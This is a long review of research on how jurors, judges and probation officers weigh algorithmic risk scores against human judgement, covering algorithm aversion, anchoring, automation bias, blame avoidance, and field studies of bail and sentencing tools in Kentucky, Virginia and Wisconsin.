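In *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making*, Krauss and Sales (2001) gave mock jurors either an expert's clinical opinion of a defendant's dangerousness or testimony based on an actuarial instrument. The clinical opinion influenced the jurors more, even after challenges that a trial allows, such as cross-examination. Since formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians, the jurors gave more weight to what was probably the weaker evidence.

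A later experiment did not find the same preference. Cox (2014), in *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case*, had students and members of the public read about a murder trial in which a clinical expert and an actuarial expert contradicted each other. Switching which side each expert testified for did not significantly change how dangerous participants thought the defendant was or what sentence they chose. However, they considered him more psychopathic when the expert who called him a psychopath relied on clinical opinion.

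The two experiments differ in design, so Cox's does not refute the earlier one. Her participants always had both kinds of testimony, which may have reduced the difference. But neither experiment supports the idea that jurors automatically defer to the expert who uses a formula.

### Giving up on a formula after seeing it fail

Psychologists have studied distrust of formulas most closely in forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played university admissions officers. They read facts about real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted on a scale from 0 to 100 how successful each had been compared with their classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kinds of facts.

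In the first stage of the experiment, some participants made 15 predictions and learned the right answers, some saw the model's predictions with the right answers, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each prediction within five points of the right answer.

The model was the better choice for every group, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in themselves did not reliably fall after they saw their own mistakes.

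In the other studies, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the payments, had people predict how American states ranked for airline passengers, and let them choose between the model and another participant. Over the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's in the first stage. The model had been more accurate for 610 of them (83%), yet the 741 as a group were among the least likely to choose it. In three of the four studies that allowed a comparison, even people who had seen the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results. In the fourth, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

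The model that people rejected in the first study was not very good. Its predictions were off by about 22 points on average, compared with 27 for the participants. It would have earned them $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions, so both were usually wrong and rejecting the model cost people about 40 cents. The model in the airline studies was much better, off by about four places compared with more than eight for the participants, but seeing its results still put people off using it.

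### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite tendency. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their guess after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was an average of earlier participants' guesses and one pound too low. Half read that it came from other people, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it.

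The researchers measured the "weight on advice", which is the change in a person's guess divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice. If someone first guesses 183 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and then guesses 174, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 45%. The average weight was 45% for advice from the algorithm and 30% for advice from other people.

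| Task | Participants | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Rank of a song in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Attraction to a possible date | 286 | 38% | 26% |

In a further experiment, people could choose their adviser, and 39 out of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of them in judgement and decision-making. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people.

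The word "appreciation" overstates how much participants relied on the algorithm. People usually do best by giving advice from one randomly chosen stranger a weight of about 50%, and the advice here deserved more because it was an average of many people's guesses. On average, participants gave the algorithm's advice too little weight, and they gave the same advice from people even less. Most stayed closer to their own first guess than to the algorithm's.

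### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, so they hadn't seen it make mistakes. Neither had the people in Dietvorst's control conditions, who, as Logg and colleagues point out, chose the model more often than a human forecast. Distrust appeared when people saw the model get things wrong. Many officials never find out whether a risk score was wrong. Dutch probation officers, for example, often don't learn whether a client reoffended.

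The type of task may also matter, but less than expected. In earlier studies, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books and jokes to a computer's, and were more likely to follow a doctor's advice about an operation than a computer's. Yet Logg's participants gave more weight to an algorithm even when predicting whether a stranger would find someone attractive, possibly because they were answering a question with a right answer rather than choosing something for themselves.

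People also prefer their own judgement to a stranger's. When Logg's team adapted Dietvorst's airline task, participants whose alternative was their own estimate preferred the algorithm less strongly than those whose alternative was another participant's. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar difference between their studies. Apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be partly overconfidence. An official who forms an opinion of a defendant before she reads his score is also choosing between her own judgement and an algorithm's.

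Expertise makes people distrust numbers more. In the last experiment in *Algorithm appreciation*, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The baseball fans made the same mistake when they ignored a simple rule and did worse than novices as a result. Judges and probation officers are more like these professionals than like the people who guessed a stranger's weight, so experiments with laypeople may overstate how much officials defer to scores.

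Control over the result reduces distrust. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its predictions, even slightly. Officials who can override a score have much more control. They may accept a tool that they would have resisted if it were binding, and then change its predictions so often that they lose much of the benefit. Some judges ignore the score altogether.

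## How do expertise and numbers combine in a score?

A Dutch probation officer who runs OxRec, an instrument built at Oxford University, gets a percentage and a label, and then has to enter her own judgment. Expertise and numerical form could each affect that judgment when she sees the score, tries to assess it, weighs it against the file, considers having to justify an override, and imagines what will happen if she is wrong.

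### A number seen first

Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later judgement, and it can begin before an official has thought about where the number came from. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested it on experienced legal professionals, who chose a sentence after considering a sentencing demand. In the first study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants that it was random, and in the third, participants threw dice to produce it. The sentences moved towards the demand in all three studies, and expertise and experience did not reduce the effect.

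In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe a study in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, a little over a third of the 22-month difference between the demands. Both demands came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The number evidently influenced the judges without an expert behind it, so a risk score might influence an official who has a low opinion of the people who built it.

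In the fourth study in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. An officer who sees "high" on her screen may similarly reread the file and notice mainly what fits that score. The score would then have influenced which reasons she found, even though she assessed them herself and so was not deferring in the strict sense. She could sincerely say that she had made up her own mind.

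Other research supports the general effect, though not necessarily its size. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarizes an analysis of anchoring in legal decisions. The pattern was similar in criminal and civil cases, though the effects were somewhat weaker in criminal ones. A competing number from the other side only partly offset the anchor, and a defendant with a high risk score often has no such number to offer.

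There is also some evidence from real courts. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of cases in which the sentence recommended by American guidelines had been miscalculated. The errors affected the sentences judges gave, even with other features of the case held constant. But a guideline also has legal authority, so anchoring may be only part of the explanation.

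Two differences make it hard to apply the sentencing experiments directly to risk scores. In the experiments, the demand and the sentence were both in months, whereas a judge who reads "36%" has to decide something that isn't a percentage. Anchoring may therefore be stronger for the Dutch officers, whose verdicts use the same three labels as OxRec. A dice throw also contains no information about the crime, so any movement towards it is a mistake, whereas an official should move somewhat towards a reasonably accurate score.

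Researchers can isolate anchoring by giving everyone the same score and varying only when they see it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, cite two studies of this kind, one in clinical imaging. People stayed closer to an algorithm's recommendation if they saw it at the start than if they first gave a provisional judgement. Anchoring is a likely explanation, since the information was the same. Another is that people are reluctant to change an answer they have committed to.

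### A source in place of reasons

Officials usually have little information with which to check a score before relying on it. Even researchers disagree about what kind of formula COMPAS uses. Albright calls it a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the company behind it publishes little about how it works, and that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a simple weighted sum. A judge cannot settle this during a hearing, so she has to rely on what she knows about the source, as did the jurors who could not follow the cancer expert's jargon.

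What a person using a score has been told about its source may matter more than whether that source is a human or a machine. *Who is the Expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021) compared how earlier experiments had described human and machine sources. The table gives five of these pairs of descriptions.

| Human adviser | Algorithm | Which advice people favoured |
|---|---|---|
| A physician | A computer program | The human's |
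| A financial expert who predicts share prices well | A statistical model that predicts share prices well | The human's |
| A doctor with a 75% success rate | A system with a 95% success rate | The algorithm's |
| Another participant | An algorithm | The algorithm's |
| A person experienced in managing operating rooms | An advanced computer system | No clear preference |

In earlier experiments on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, people tended to favour human advice when the human was an expert, and the algorithm's when the human was just another participant. Those experiments also differed in their tasks and methods, so Hou and Jung ran three of their own. By changing only how the advisers were described, they got people to follow the algorithm more in one experiment and the human more in another. Differences in how competent each adviser seemed helped explain the results,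 which is another reason why the earlier experiments appear to conflict.

An agency could therefore make its staff more or less willing to follow a score without changing the formula. Whether that would be good depends on what the agency tells them. A success rate of 95% is a track record, which Goldman considers perhaps the best reason to trust an expert. The description "an advanced computer system" sounds impressive but is no evidence of accuracy.

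People can also keep deferring to something labeled an expert after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues report that Dijkstra's participants still agreed more with an "expert system" than with a human after seeing the system make errors. Dietvorst's participants, however, lost confidence in a forecasting model after seeing it make errors. The difference may partly be that Dijkstra's participants read arguments, while Dietvorst's saw only predictions. A risk score is more like a prediction than an argument.

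### One number beside a case history

An official has to weigh a score against everything else she knows. A percentage is easier to compare than a case file, so if quantification fixation affects judgments of defendants as it does judgments of job candidates, she will give the score extra weight.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how much weight people give a risk score. They built a score from the records of 47,141 American defendants, using age, type of offence, missed court dates, and earlier arrests and convictions. Its AUC was 0.67, comparable to that of the tools courts use. They recruited 554 people online and showed each one short profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, and earned more for more accurate estimates. A randomly chosen group of 304 also saw the score.

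Because both groups judged the same 500 defendants, the researchers could estimate the score's influence on each prediction. They divided the gap between the two groups' averages by the gap between the unaided average and the score, much as Logg's team had calculated the weight on advice. The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own judgement. Yet their predictions matched it exactly only 40.8% of the time, so an agreement rate would have been a poor measure of the score's influence.

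Of the 156 people who described their approach, 79 started from the score and adjusted it, and 58 formed their own opinion first, then took the score into account. Ten simply followed the score, and nine ignored it.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as a Dutch officer might have done when the software miscalculated a client's risk. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A call screener might do this if she closed a worrying report because of the family's low score.

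The accuracy of the predictions suggests that an influence of 0.61 is not automation bias, though it may look like it. Green and Chen scored each prediction from 0 to 1, with 1 for complete certainty in the right answer. They also measured the false alarm rate, which is the share of well-behaved defendants whom a prediction would have classed as likely to break their conditions of release.

| | Average mark | False alarms |
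|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score made people more accurate, but on average they gave it too little weight, and following it completely would have helped them more. They had no useful extra information to justify departing from it, since the profiles added only race and gender to the facts in the formula.

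None of the three did very well, however. Anyone who answered 50% every time would have got 0.75. About 30% of the defendants in the full data set missed court or were arrested. If the 500 in the experiment were typical, someone who answered 30% every time would have got about 0.79, slightly more than the people who saw the score.

A score's average influence can also hide differences in when people follow it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) distinguish automation bias from selective adherence, following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. An official with automation bias would accept a mistaken "low" as readily as a mistaken "high". An official who adheres selectively might accept "high" for a member of a group she already considers dangerous but question it for someone else.

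Some of Green and Chen's results fit this description. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. But when the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups (0.61 and 0.60). People did not resist low scores for Black defendants, as they should have if they had been discounting whatever contradicted a stereotype.

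In these cases the score raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that was not statistically significant in one of the two analyses. The gap was larger in how often people went above the score, which they did in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race did not reliably explain this gap once the researchers accounted for other facts. People tended to go above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, which the score already included, and Black defendants had more of these on average. Counting arrests and convictions twice can therefore produce a racial difference even when people make no reference to race.

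These participants were not officials, but judges also seem to follow advice selectively. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2019) in which judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants or lenient ones for older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to judges' long-standing practice of treating youth as a reason for leniency. That practice is a legal norm rather than a stereotype, so selective use of a score does not always show prejudice.

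### The cost of overriding

An official who has decided that a score is wrong may still follow it because disagreeing takes more effort. COMPAS users, for example, have to record a reason when they override its score but not when they agree with it.

The calculation is the same as for choosing a cut-off, except that it uses the judge's own losses, including any damage to her career. Let p be the chance that a defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released, C the judge's loss from releasing someone who does, and D her loss from detaining someone who would have behaved well. She detains a defendant when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × D, so her threshold for p is D / (C + D). If C is 4 and D is 1, the threshold is 20%.

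McLaughlin and Spiess consider what happens if every departure from a recommendation carries a fixed penalty, whether or not the decision turns out well. Suppose that having to explain an override is a penalty of 0.5 for the judge, on the same scale. If the recommendation is to release, detaining the defendant incurs this penalty, and her threshold for detention rises from 20% to 30%. If the recommendation is to detain, the threshold falls to 10%. She would detain a man whose risk she puts at 15%, although she would have released him without the recommendation.

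A large enough fixed loss from overriding a recommendation can make her follow one she knows is wrong. If the loss from an override were 1.5, she would detain a man she was certain was harmless, because the loss from wrongly detaining him is only 1. This seems unlikely for a decision about someone's liberty, but easier to imagine in an office where each override requires a form and a supervisor's signature.

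It is uncertain how much the effort of justifying an override matters in practice. A 2011 Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could easily override the recommendation. Albright writes that they only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to an officer on the phone. The recommendation still changed many decisions, so the effort of overriding it can't be the main explanation there. Having to give a reason also creates a record of who departed from the recommendation, which may matter if the decision goes wrong.

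### Who gets the blame

When a released defendant commits a serious crime, people ask why the judge let him go. A judge who followed a recommendation can point to it. If this halves the harm to her from wrongly releasing someone, C falls from 4 to 2, and her threshold rises from 20% to 33%. She now releases a defendant with a 25% risk, whom she would have kept in jail without the recommendation, even though her estimate of his risk has not changed.

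This is essentially how Albright explains the Kentucky judges' behaviour. If recommendations influenced judges only by informing them about risk, a recommendation based on risk levels they already knew should have had no effect. She also notes that judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In another of her examples, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later killed someone, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. These are anecdotes, but they show how an official can avoid blame by following a recommendation and attract it by departing from one.

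McLaughlin and Spiess treat this idea formally. Their model differs only in that it adds a penalty for errors made by going against the recommendation, rather than reducing the penalty for errors made by following it. With C at 4 and D at 1, either version can produce the same threshold.

| Situation | Cost of wrongly releasing | Cost of wrongly detaining | Detain if risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
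| No recommendation | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Release recommended, and following it halves the blame | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Release recommended, and defying it adds 1 to the cost of an error | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Detention recommended, and defying it adds 4 to the cost of an error | 8 | 1 | 11% |

The second row is the more plausible account of a release recommendation. A judge is unlikely to be blamed for wrongly detaining someone, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released. McLaughlin and Spiess make this point themselves and focus on the last row, where a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain.

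They suggest two reasons why an error might be worse for a judge when she has gone against the recommendation. First, people who evaluate judges are supposed to look at a judge's reasoning rather than at what happened afterwards, but an evaluator who knows that a released man committed a crime may find the reasoning less convincing. Second, people generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a judge may treat the recommended action as the starting point from which she measures losses. If errors against the recommendation feel twice as bad to her, D rises from 1 to 2 when the recommendation is release, and C rises from 4 to 8 when it is detention. The last two rows show these figures, which apply even if nobody else blames her.

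In this model, fear of blame has no effect on a judge who is certain of the right decision, because she expects no error. It matters most in doubtful cases, where an error is likely whatever she does. An override, however, carries a fixed burden that she bears even if she turns out to be right.

Fear of blame can also keep a judge from acting on what she knows. Suppose a score leads to a recommendation to detain, but at the hearing she learns that the defendant now has a job and somewhere to live, and she puts his risk at 15%. Without the extra blame, she would release him because his risk is below her threshold of 20%. The extra blame lowers that threshold to 11%, so she detains him. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings the loss of the judge's knowledge is so large that even the best-designed recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation.

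That conclusion assumes that the judge weighed the two errors correctly, which she may not have done. If the public considers wrongful release only twice as bad as wrongful detention, the right threshold is 33%, and a judge who fears bad press and uses 20% detains too many people. A release recommendation that halves the blame would correct this. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that recommendations can improve decisions in this way when the official's priorities differ from the tool designers'.

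Researchers can use elections to test whether blame matters to real judges, because a visible mistake is most damaging just before a vote. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the additional detentions seem to have prevented little of it.

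This fits the blame model, but the recommendation may not have been the cause. If an approaching election doubles C from 4 to 8, the threshold falls to 11% even without a recommendation. Judges would then detain more people, and would appear to follow the recommendation more closely in high-risk cases. To show that judges face blame for defying the recommendation, researchers would have to compare defendants with similar risks, only some of whom had a recommendation to detain.

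Albright also cites Hausman (2024), who found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement officers released half as many people after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the officers may have been responding partly to that change.

### Does the label strengthen the number?

A risk score may simply add the advantages of numbers to those of expertise, without either strengthening the other. Anchoring requires a number but apparently no expert, since dice and a computer science student were enough to produce it. Ease of comparison also depends on the number. Trust in a source that people cannot check depends on the label, and protection from blame depends on official approval, so an approved recommendation in words could also offer that protection.

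The label and the number reinforce each other if the label has a larger effect on a numerical prediction than on a worded one. Suppose officers rate 30 of 100 clients as high risk after reading a colleague's prediction in words. Giving the colleague's prediction as a number raises this to 38, and attributing the worded prediction to a scientific instrument raises it to 36. If the two effects only add up, a numerical prediction from the instrument should produce 44 high ratings (30 + 8 + 6). More than 44 would show reinforcement. Fewer would suggest that the effects overlap, perhaps because people already assume that a precise percentage comes from an expert.

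There is so far no good evidence that expertise and numbers reinforce each other in a risk score. The main experiments did not vary the two independently. Chang and colleagues varied whether information appeared as a number, but not who supplied it. Hou and Jung varied how they described the advisers, but did not compare numbers with words. Krauss and Sales compared a clinician's opinion with testimony based on an actuarial instrument, but this changed both the source and the form of the evidence, so their result cannot separate the effects of the two.

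*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* examines people's preferences among prediction models whose inputs were chosen by an expert, by an algorithm, or by both. Overall, participants liked the combined model best, then the expert's, then the algorithm's. The order depended partly on what was being predicted. When the question was whether a home team would win, participants still preferred the combined model, but the other two were equally popular.

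When participants made decisions, however, they relied on the combined model no more than on the others. They relied on advice more for medical questions than for sports questions, and less when they were confident in their own decision. An agency that describes its tool as the joint work of experts and an algorithm may therefore make it more popular with staff without making them more likely to follow it.

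## How much do risk scores change judges' decisions?

People in Green and Chen's experiment moved their estimates more than halfway towards the score. Judges know more about each case and are accountable for the result, and their responses to scores vary much more. Some studies found large changes in their decisions, while a randomised trial found almost none.

Courts rarely let researchers decide at random which judges see a score, so most of the studies compare decisions before and after a new law, or compare people just above a cut-off score with people just below it. People on either side of the cut-off are much alike apart from their label or recommendation.

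### Kentucky's bail law

When a judge in Kentucky sets money bail, the defendant has to put up money to get out of jail. At the time of the studies, a pretrial officer interviewed each arrested person, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge then decided in a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk.

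Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges set bail quite differently after the law, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges went back to their old habits.

Bail decisions can change much more than release rates because many people pay their bail. Suppose judges stop requiring money from 15 of every 100 defendants. If ten of those 15 would have paid anyway, only five more people get out of jail. Risk scores will therefore appear to influence judges more in a study that counts bail decisions than in one that counts releases, even if both studies cover the same judges.

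Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, which also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Judges therefore saw a different mix of defendants afterwards. Her results show that the reform had a modest effect that faded, but not how much of that effect came from the scores, the recommendation or the other changes.

### The same prediction with a new recommendation

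Albright used the same law to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky calculated risk the same way from March 2011 to June 2013. Officers answered a list of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 was "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high", and officers told the judge only the level. After June 2011, judges still received the risk level, but for people at low or moderate risk it came with a recommendation.

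Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases. She left out the offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests, and she used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the law made no recommendation for them. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got "lenient bail", meaning release without money bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points compared with the high-risk group, an increase of about half.

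Lenient bail became more common at every score. Among people with a score of 0, the share receiving it rose by 14.8 percentage points, from 60%. Among people with a score of 13, the highest in the moderate range, the share rose by 10.1 percentage points, from 18%.

Although the law's recommendation had a large influence on judges, they still demanded money from more than half of the people for whom it recommended leniency. The share of these people given lenient bail rose 15 points, from 31% to 46%. The legislature had asked for a much bigger change than judges were willing to make. It recommended leniency in 90% of all cases, when only 32% had been getting lenient bail. To match what judges were already doing, it would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

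Albright then looked at the cut-off between 13 and 14 points, where the recommendation stopped. After the law, people just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than people just above it. The recommendation accounts for only part of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for people below the cut-off and "high" for people above it, and people just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among people with 14 points.

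One complication is that the officer and judge could skip the risk level before the law, so some judges may have started hearing it only when they started hearing the recommendation. To estimate how often judges heard the risk level before the law, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. The difference at that cut-off was 9.9 points after the law and 7.9 points before it. If judges responded to the risk level in the same way whenever they heard it, they must have heard it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

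So up to a fifth of the label's effect could be included in the 6.2 points. At the upper cut-off, the label's effect is at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), and a fifth of that is 1.6. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions for these borderline cases.

As a further check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges don't need to be told that such people are low risk, but the group's chance of lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

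Together these tests are good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without telling judges anything new about risk. The exact range is less certain. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and her figure of 80% depends on the gap between 7.9 and 9.9 points, which could be due to chance. The court records also don't show what officers and judges said on the phone. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated the effect for borderline cases at 50%, and in December 2025 she listed the paper as still under revision for a journal.

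The recommendation also had the authority of state law. Judges may have followed it because it protected them from blame, as Albright suggests, or because they felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes. A recommendation from a county agency or a software company might influence them less.

### Why the law helped white defendants more

In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright found that score-based recommendations made bail decisions less equal by race, even though defendants with the same score received the same recommendation. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk had similar chances of lenient bail. The law raised those chances by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants, and the difference remained among people with identical scores.

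If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because the tool rated more of them high risk. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference arose because judges in areas with more Black defendants changed their decisions less in response to the law. When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. If the Black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points higher, the judge's response was about 4 points smaller.

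Leniency can increase more for white defendants than for Black defendants even if no judge treats the two groups differently. In a hypothetical example, Judge A sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and becomes 20 points more lenient towards all of them. Judge B sees 50 of each and becomes 5 points more lenient towards all of them. Across both courts, leniency rises by an average of 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants.

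Albright could not establish why judges in some places responded less. They may have had more experience, or they may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection where they worked. The main text of the April 2025 version omits the racial analysis, but Stevenson had already found a similar pattern across Kentucky.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores for two groups of offenders to its sentencing guidelines, which judges could ignore. The guidelines recommended keeping nonviolent offenders with low scores out of jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence.

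Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just on either side of the cut-offs:

| Offenders | Recommendation | Chance of incarceration | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
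| Nonviolent, just below the cut-off | Keep out of jail or prison | 6 points lower | About 23% shorter |
| Sex offenders, just above the cut-off | Allow a longer sentence | 6 points higher | 34% longer |

These effects are substantial, given that the people compared had almost the same score. But when the guidelines recommended keeping a nonviolent offender out of jail or prison, judges did so less than half the time.

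The comparison at the cut-off cannot show whether Virginia's judges became more lenient overall, because they might have been more lenient towards people below it, harsher towards people above it, or both. Stevenson and Doleac therefore also compared offenders eligible for a risk score with ineligible offenders, before and after Virginia introduced the tool. For nonviolent offenders, the chance of incarceration and the average sentence did not change. Judges had given shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two changes cancelled out.

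Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that giving longer sentences to riskier people reduced crime, although it should have. This is partly because judges were lenient towards young people, who reoffend more often and so get higher scores. The tool made young offenders 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, and made their sentences 12% longer. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

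A judge may give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than his risk score would support, even while agreeing that he is likely to reoffend. Researchers who count such decisions as prediction errors will overestimate how much a score could improve sentencing.

Stevenson and Doleac considered two other reasons why crime did not fall. One was that prison might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but their data suggested that prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the score might be a poor predictor. Even their own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it still separated many higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Judges may also have already known much of the information the score provided.

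Virginia's sex offender tool left sex offenders as a group less likely to be incarcerated and with shorter sentences, even though the state's sentencing commission had wanted longer sentences for high-risk offenders and the tool could only raise the recommended range. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they had more to lose from a wrongful release than from a wrongful detention, so a low score may have protected them from political criticism for being lenient.

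The tool did not change racial disparities across Virginia overall, though the data cannot rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Kentucky, the gap widened because judges with many Black defendants responded least. Whether a tool increases racial disparities therefore depends on who uses it as well as on how it calculates scores.

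Judges in Virginia also appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, unlike Kentucky and Virginia, let researchers decide at random for each case whether the judge would receive the PSA before the bail hearing.

In an analysis of the trial published in 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved after release. They also found evidence, which they considered only suggestive, that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky. Such opposite changes could hide some of the PSA's influence in the overall result, as in Virginia.

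Ben-Michael and colleagues, including Imai, published the latest paper from the trial in 2025. They found that seeing the PSA's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail any more accurate, and that the recommendations misclassified more people than judges working without them did.

This is the best design of any study of judges and scores, but it covers a single county, which may not be typical. The result is also compatible with Albright's. The judge in Dane County received a prediction and a recommendation together, with no new law urging leniency, whereas Kentucky's legislature had endorsed one particular decision.

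### Are judges right to override the score?

Judges who override a risk score may be using important information that the tool left out, or they may be making a less accurate decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better.

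Angelova and colleagues report in a 2022 version of the paper that the city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s. The version of the tool they studied gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest, mostly with regular check-ins by phone or in person. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its release recommendations and over half of its detention recommendations. When the recommendation changed from release to detention, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. Judges were therefore responding to the tool about a decade after the city introduced risk scores, which suggests that a score's influence need not fade as it did in Kentucky.

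Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a lenient judge could look worse than a strict algorithm just because releasing more people leads to more missed court dates and arrests. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 people, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the number would have been only 12 among the 80 people with the lowest risk scores, the algorithm would have chosen better.

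But the judge detained some of those 80 people. To estimate how they would have behaved if released, the researchers relied, as Kleinberg's team did, on the court assigning cases to its roughly 60 judges more or less at random. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants, judges who release 70% see 10% of them get into trouble, judges who release 80% see 11%, and judges who release 90% see 12%. If the pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see 13%.

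By this method, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random whom to override. These results fit the older experiments in which people who could change a formula's answer usually made it worse.

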